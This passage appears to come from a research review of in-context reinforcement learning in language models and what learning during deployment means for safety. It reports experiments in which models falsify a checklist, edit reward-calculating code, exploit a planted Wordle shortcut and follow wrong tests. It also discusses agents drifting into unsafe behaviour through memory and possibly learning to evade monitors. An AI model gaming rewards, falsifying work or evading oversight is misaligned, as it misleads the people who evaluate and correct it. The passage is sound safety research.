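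In a further test, GPT-4.1 mini had to reconstruct the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles alone. The reward was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the answer. The model scored 0.59 after 200 rounds, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent answers. The papers were published after its training data ended, so it could hardly have memorised the abstracts, and the result is good evidence that the rewards guided its answers. But ROUGE-recall does not penalise extra words, so part of the gain could come from longer answers. That would be a mild case of in-context reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the feedback during use.

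In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon and colleagues tested the role of reward more directly. They found that false or missing rewards barely changed the improvement of Qwen-3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on 40 problems from each of two programming benchmarks and 40 ScienceWorld tasks. Each run built up its own history, so the conditions differed in the earlier attempts included in the prompt as well as in the rewards.

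A second experiment removed this complication. The group took five earlier attempts at each programming problem and showed the same five every time, with true, flipped or random rewards. Six models worked on 60 problems each, which gave 360 pairs of task and model:

- In 213 pairs, the attempts with true rewards brought no improvement over answering without them.
- In 133 pairs, the model improved, but flipped or random rewards worked at least as well as true ones.
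- In 14 pairs, the model improved and true rewards worked best.

The last number overstates the evidence that reward doesn't matter. If rewards had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would score best in at least a third of the improved pairs by chance. They did so in under a tenth, so ties were probably common, and the group counted ties as cases where the model improved regardless of reward. When attempts accumulated over time, up to half of the improved tasks on one programming benchmark were reward-sensitive.

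The averages also don't rule out a modest effect. On ScienceWorld, runs with true rewards scored 0.8 points lower than runs with random ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.4 points lower to 7.9 points higher. That interval includes an advantage for true rewards as large as the five-point difference between Song's method and Self-Refine.

Kwon's group also tested how the model used its earlier attempts. With no attempts in the prompt, 16.3% of Qwen's programs matched one of ten stored attempts. Adding those attempts to the prompt raised the figure to 34.3%, and including their true rewards lowered it only to 30.5%. Rewards did steer the model toward the best attempt, which it repeated in 3.0% of its answers when the label was correct and 1.6% when the group flipped it. But moving that attempt to the end of the list raised the figure to 13.2%. Telling the model not to repeat its failures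 made almost no difference.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that this is ordinary in-context learning, in which a model learns the general form of an answer from examples and makes little use of their labels. Even programs with a deliberate syntax error were about as useful in the prompt as intact ones, while attempts at a different problem were much less useful.

### Why the two papers differ

| | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
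|---|---|---|
| Main models | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen-3.5-9B, plus five other small or mid-sized models |
| Main tasks | Game of 24, creative writing, ScienceWorld | Two programming benchmarks, ScienceWorld |
| Feedback | Scores for individual steps in two of the tasks | One score per program or episode |
| Instructions | Explore, or aim for higher reward | For programming, only a note that past attempts and scores follow |
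| Changes to reward | Set to zero or removed | Flipped, randomized or removed |

The kind of feedback probably matters. A high score for the first step in the Game of 24 identifies a partial solution worth keeping, but the share of tests a program passes does not show which line is wrong. The form of the reward also mattered. When Kwon's group replaced numerical rewards in ScienceWorld with words such as "failure" and "success", swapping these words did reduce performance.

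The prompt's instructions are a less likely explanation. Kwon's ScienceWorld prompt told the model to imitate high-scoring attempts and avoid low-scoring ones, and the group reports the same pattern with prompts that asked for exploration or reasoning about rewards.

Model size could also contribute. Kwon and colleagues tested no model with more than 100 billion parameters, and their open models had four to nine billion. Song's group found that 29% of the attention heads they examined in Qwen3-32B responded to the reward labels, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This shows that the model registers rewards, as Kwon's group also found in a smaller model, but not that rewards determine its next answer. Neither group flipped the rewards in the Game of 24, which would be the most direct test of Song's largest gain.

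### Training language models across episodes

If language models use rewards poorly by default, training might help. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied the central idea of RL² to Qwen3 models. The model plays three episodes of the same task in a row, with the earlier episodes still in its context. Its training reward is the number of episodes it wins, so using the first episode to gather information can increase its reward. For each task, the training algorithm compares four of these three-episode series and makes the choices in the more successful ones more likely.

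The group trained the model on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then tested it on mazes and Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden sequence. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same games with a reward for single episodes. The table gives the success rates of the eight-billion-parameter model in the third episode.

| Test game | Before training | Single-episode training | Cross-episode training |
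|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Mastermind | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

The cross-episode model improved from each episode to the next in both games. Larger models gained most in the third episode and little in the first, consistent with size mainly helping them use earlier experience. The 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort.

This comes closer than the 2022 experiments to the test Sam Marks had asked for, in which a model learns a different kind of task from those in its training. However, of the two test games, Mastermind is closer to the training tasks than the maze is. It closely resembles Wordle, since both require the player to deduce a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses. The gain over single-episode training was also much larger in Mastermind than in the maze. After failing a first episode, the cross-episode model visited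 an average of 4.69 new states in the second, compared with 4.11 after single-episode training and 1.64 before any training, so most of the increase in exploration came from ordinary single-episode reinforcement learning.

The context limit of about 32,000 tokens restricted each series to three episodes, so it is unknown whether the models would keep improving over more. The RL² maze agents, which were trained on series of two episodes, did not improve beyond the second. The experiments also do not isolate the role of reward. A model that remembers dead ends can do better on its next attempt even if it ignores its score, and Lin and colleagues did not test their models with false rewards.

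## What learning at inference time means for safety, 2024 to 2026

How easily people can undo what a model learns after release depends on where the model stores it. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish learning in the context, in a stored memory and in the weights.

| Where the learning is kept | How long it lasts | Example | Main concerns |
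|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Until the session ends | Repeated attempts at a task in one prompt | Reward hacking, harm while exploring, drift in long sessions |
| Stored memory | Until someone deletes it | A chatbot's notes about a user | The same, plus bad habits that carry over, outdated safety tests and gradual changes of goals |
| Weights | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Experimental systems that train on their users' reactions | All of these, plus loss of safety training and changes that nobody can read |

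In the strict sense, in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) happens only within the context. If an agent saves its attempts and rewards and loads them into a later session, it has a stored memory, and the longer-term safety concerns also apply.

### In-context reward hacking

Reward hacking usually develops during training, when weight updates reinforce exploiting a flaw in the reward. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feedback in the context could produce reward hacking with the weights fixed.

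They used four OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview) and five tasks from an earlier study, which ranged from flattering the user to editing the code that calculates the reward. In the task with the most detailed results, the model had a checklist of unfinished research work and could score well only by altering the checklist to make the work look complete. After a low-scoring attempt, the model saw its reward, wrote down how it might do better and tried again, with its earlier attempts and reflections still in context.

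GPT-4o mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 independent single attempts, but did so in 2% of the series with reflection. GPT-4o falsified it in 0.2% of single attempts. With reflection, the highest rate for any model was 97%, and more capable models tended to find the trick sooner. Extra attempts alone cannot explain the 97% rate, since ten independent attempts with a 0.2% chance each would include a success only about 2% of the time. On the most serious task, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini ever edited its reward code.

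These tasks offered no honest way to get a high score, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a model would cheat when honest work could also score well. Some of the models' reasoning also suggested misplaced helpfulness, as they tried to finish the remaining work although the prompt had told them it was too late. The single attempts included neither a reward nor a request to reflect, so the comparison does not show which of the two made the difference. The request to reflect may have mattered more than the reward, since false rewards made so little difference in the tests by Kwon, Koh and colleagues.

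McKee-Reid and colleagues also used successful attempts from such series to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on the easier tasks. In two of three runs, the resulting model edited its reward code in very rare cases, even on a first attempt with no reflection. Fine-tuning on successful single attempts never led to this, but only one of those three runs reached that test because the other two stopped early. This is weak evidence that tricks a model discovers in context can persist outside it if developers train on the transcripts.

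*Honesty to Subterfuge* predates current models, but *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer ones. The models it tested played series of ten Wordle games with a planted way to find the solution, and kept their memory between games. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to find the shortcut, then used it almost every time. Two other models never used it. The paper calls hacking "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that once a model has found the shortcut, its memory contains directions for using it again, whether or not the reward has reinforced anything.

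### When the feedback is wrong

A model can also go wrong by trusting bad feedback. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, studied models that write a program, see one test that it fails, and revise it over several turns. In 184 programming problems, they swapped the expected outputs of two tests, which made both tests wrong. The models could not alter the tests. A separate set of correct tests, hidden from the models, measured whether each program worked.

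All six models in the experiment produced fewer correct programs after revision than before it. For most of them, the largest drop came at the first revision. GPT-5 tended to change a program to satisfy a wrong test, then change it back when it was next given a correct one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse from turn to turn, although it kept improving on the same kind of problem when the tests were correct.

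Few of these failures looked like deliberate cheating. In most models, the most common kind was what Chen and colleagues call semantic drifting, in which the model solves a different problem from the one it was given. The model often appeared to conclude from the incorrect test that it had misread the instructions. A human programmer might make the same mistake, and "reward hacking" is a loose name for it. It still causes the same practical problem as deliberate cheating, because the model gives up a correct answer in response to something in its context.

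COBALT is a method for training models to revise code. It improved the models' performance on ordinary problems but made them more likely to follow wrong tests. The researchers then added examples with wrong tests to the training data. The table gives the number of turns that GPT-5 judged to contain hacking.

| Model | Before training | After COBALT | After COBALT with wrong tests included |
|---|---|---|---|
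| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

The counts may exaggerate the harm from ordinary COBALT training, because a model that writes more correct programs has more that it can break. The benefit of the added examples is clearer. Over eight revisions, the Qwen model's share of correct programs rose by 2.8 percentage points to 50.5% with the examples, but fell from 47.0% to 41.4% without them.

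The same swapping procedure produced the wrong tests in both training and the experiment, so other kinds of bad feedback might still mislead the model. The model also did slightly worse on a separate benchmark with correct tests, probably because it had become more reluctant to act on feedback. Some loss is hard to avoid, since a model that sees only a failed test often can't tell whether the test or the program is wrong.

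### Testing a system that keeps changing

Safety tests usually take place before release, and their results are useful only if the released system keeps behaving as it did in the test. The checklist experiment shows that behaviour can change even when the weights stay fixed. Ten thousand single attempts would have suggested that GPT-4o mini does not falsify checklists, but a few rounds of feedback led it to do so.

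Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the problem in terms of a system's state, z, which includes everything it carries over from earlier interactions. Its response to an input x has the probability distribution p(· | z, x). For a frozen system that treats every query separately, z never changes, so evaluators can learn what they need to know by testing many inputs. For a system that learns, z depends on its history, so two copies of the same model can come to behave differently after serving different users. Ordinary use can shift z in harmful ways, and an attacker can also steer the system gradually through a series of requests that each look harmless.

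Some evidence suggests that memory alone can make an earlier test misleading. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), agents that accumulated records of past successes and failures developed unsafe behaviour that the same language models never showed without memory. In one scenario, an agent's safety held steady for many rounds and then collapsed at round 60. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how this can happen. An agent saves interactions that received good feedback, then retrieves them as guides for similar requests. If users reward the agent for bending a rule, its memory fills with examples of bending it. This resembles ICRL with saved histories, except that the reward also determines which experiences the agent keeps.

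Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system develops over time instead of testing it at a single point. Evaluators would run many copies of the system through long series of interactions, using scripted inputs, simulated users or tasks that the system chooses for itself. At regular intervals they would pause learning in each copy and measure its capabilities and tendencies. They could then use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a system's behaviour will change, given its current state and upcoming inputs.

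Such predictions work only if similar histories lead to similar behaviour. The group warns that a learning system may be chaotic, so that tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible. It may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which the tests never reach. Tests can demonstrate chaos with a single pair of diverging histories but can't rule it out, however many runs are well behaved. A monitor could easily miss an event like the sudden collapse at round 60. The group therefore also recommends building systems that are easier to predict, for example by limiting how much experience they accumulate or by pausing and reversing their learning when predictions become unreliable.

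The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes a narrower argument, about models whose weights change during use. Its example is a hypothetical coding assistant that updates its weights according to whether users accept its suggestions. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, even though no one is attacking it. Testing it continually might not solve the problem, because it could learn from the tests how to pass them.

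The essay suggests several remedies:

- Regulators could limit how far a system may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and require a new test when it exceeds the limit.
- Developers could keep detailed logs of what the system learned.
- They could separate the parts of the system that learn from the parts responsible for safe behaviour.
- Researchers could check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, although the tools for this are still immature.

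The two proposals differ over memory. In the Oxford essay, Fazl Barez sets it aside as a simpler problem, because someone can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Barez also co-wrote Pacchiardi's paper, which covers contexts and memories as well. Both positions are reasonable, since memory is easier to repair, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and a test at release won't reveal it.

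ICRL in the strict sense is the easiest case to test because the weights are fixed. Evaluators can clear the context, replay a history and measure how the model responds, but there are too many possible histories to test them all.

### Goals that change with experience

A more speculative concern is that experience could change a system's goals as well as its methods. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that this could happen without any change to the system's stated values. An agent uses its beliefs about the world to apply those values, so a new belief can change what they require. Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. Similarly, an agent told to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people. If it stored that conclusion, it would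 act very differently under the same instructions.

Herd expects companies to give agents memory anyway, because a worker who can't remember anything new is of little use in most jobs. Blocking only the dangerous lessons would be difficult, since the same mechanism stores both useful facts and beliefs that change how the agent understands its goals. An agent that reflected on its values might also make them more consistent. Herd thinks the result would be hard to predict, and leaves open whether it would be good or bad.

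*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes two more ways that continual learning could make agents less safe. First, developers can choose training tasks carefully, but an agent that learns on the job learns from whatever its job rewards. People whose pay depends on billable hours may become less honest about their time, and the post suggests that agents could change in similar ways. Second, one copy of an agent could pass its goals to others through shared memory. Goals that involve gaining influence might spread most easily, because an agent that has them also has a reason to pass them on.

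The post also argues that safety training would lose its "last-mover advantage". Developers can currently make safety training one of the last things to shape a model before release, and then test the result. A model that keeps learning after release would continue to change after that training and testing. For example, it could acquire dangerous knowledge that developers had removed from its training data, or learn how to evade the systems that monitor it.

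These are arguments about what more capable agents might do. Herd's own evidence is a set of anecdotes, which Herd had not tried to reproduce, about chatbots that claimed to be self-aware or made radical statements in long conversations. The LessWrong post cites cases in which chatbot personas persuaded users to spread prompts that recreate them, but those personas depended on people to carry the text between chats. The memory experiments in *Your Agent May Misevolve* are more systematic, but they show that an agent's behaviour became less safe, which could happen without any change in its goals. For example, an agent that copies a bad example from its memory may simply be imitating it.

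These arguments apply even if the agent does not search internally for plans, as a mesa-optimizer does. But such changes would probably be more dangerous if the agent could plan effectively towards its new goals. Herd suggests giving existing language models a simple memory and observing how their beliefs develop in text-based virtual worlds, which would not require a highly capable agent.

### Reading, clearing and limiting the context

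Learning in text has safety advantages over learning in weights. People or monitoring software can read a context or memory file, remove a harmful entry, or delete everything and return to the system that evaluators tested. Developers can also cap how much the system stores. According to the LessWrong post, updates are much less risky when they are limited and readable, and companies probably won't release agents to the public without those limits. The post also suggests that readable memory could let monitors examine which information an agent has saved and help the agent give a fuller account of its past actions.

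These advantages do not apply equally to every kind of ICRL. The recurrent networks of 2016 stored their experience as a list of numbers that people could erase but not read. A transformer's context is a readable record of what happened, but it doesn't show what the model concluded from it. Deleting a memory also removes anything useful the agent had learned from it, so users may be reluctant to do so. The LessWrong post counts the ease of copying text as a disadvantage, because an agent could reproduce its acquired personality elsewhere without stealing any weights.

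Another reason for reassurance is that in-context learning may remain weak, as Sam Marks predicted, and a weak learner has less opportunity to go wrong. The COBALT results are a reason for caution, because a model that makes little use of a numerical score may still respond strongly to a failed test that specifies the exact output required.

### Learning within a cost limit

An agent that learns by trial and error can do damage while it is still learning, even if it ends up behaving well. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini and colleagues addressed this with a method called SCARED. The agent receives a cost as well as a reward after each action, and a user sets a budget, δ, for the total cost of an episode. The agent should maximize its total reward across episodes while keeping the expected cost of each episode within δ.

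During training, the method adjusts the agent's weights to maximise this quantity:

L = E[Σₖ Gₖ] − λ Σₖ max(0, E[Cₖ] − δ)

Here Gₖ is the total reward in episode k, Cₖ is its total cost, and λ sets the size of the penalty. λ rises if the worst episode exceeds the budget and falls if every episode stays below it. Suppose the budget is 5 and two episodes have expected costs of 8 and 3. The penalty counts the first episode's excess of 3 and gives no credit for the second being under budget. Without this rule, an agent could offset a reckless first episode, when it knows least about the dangers, with a careful second one.

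At test time, the agent also receives its remaining budget as an input. The group tested it on a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles (for example, 25), on simulated robots that had to find a goal without sensing hazards from a distance, and on simulated running robots with a hidden speed limit. In all environments, the agent earned more reward and incurred lower costs as it gained experience. Nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. With a larger budget, the agent explored more boldly and earned more reward.

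Moeini and colleagues also proved that, under idealised conditions, the training procedure converges only to policies that earn the most reward possible within the budget. The proof concerns expected costs, so even an ideal agent could exceed its budget in some episodes.

Average costs can conceal such failures, as later work on algorithm distillation by Kwon and colleagues shows with two simulated running robots. Their method, A-Lag, predicts the immediate cost of each possible action and makes costly actions less likely. If an episode goes over budget, A-Lag applies a stronger correction in the next one. Compared with a version of safe algorithm distillation (Safe AD) that learned from the same data, A-Lag had a lower average cost in all five environments but earned less reward by the end in four.

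| Robot | Method | Episodes over budget | Average excess in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Safe AD | 35.6% | About 6 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 18.4% | About 12 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 12.3% | About 20 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 15.8% | About 13 |

With A-Lag, the Ant robot exceeded its limit half as often but by twice as much. HalfCheetah exceeded its limit more often, despite a lower average cost. Which result is safer depends on whether many small violations do more harm than a few large ones. A-Lag also looks only one step ahead, so it can't avoid an action that is harmless now but leads to danger later. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead filters actions by their predicted future cost.

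All of these experiments used small simulated worlds in which the exact cost of every action was known. A language-model agent working with email or company files has no cost signal unless someone defines one. Moeini and colleagues caution that their method does not protect against hazards the cost signal omits.
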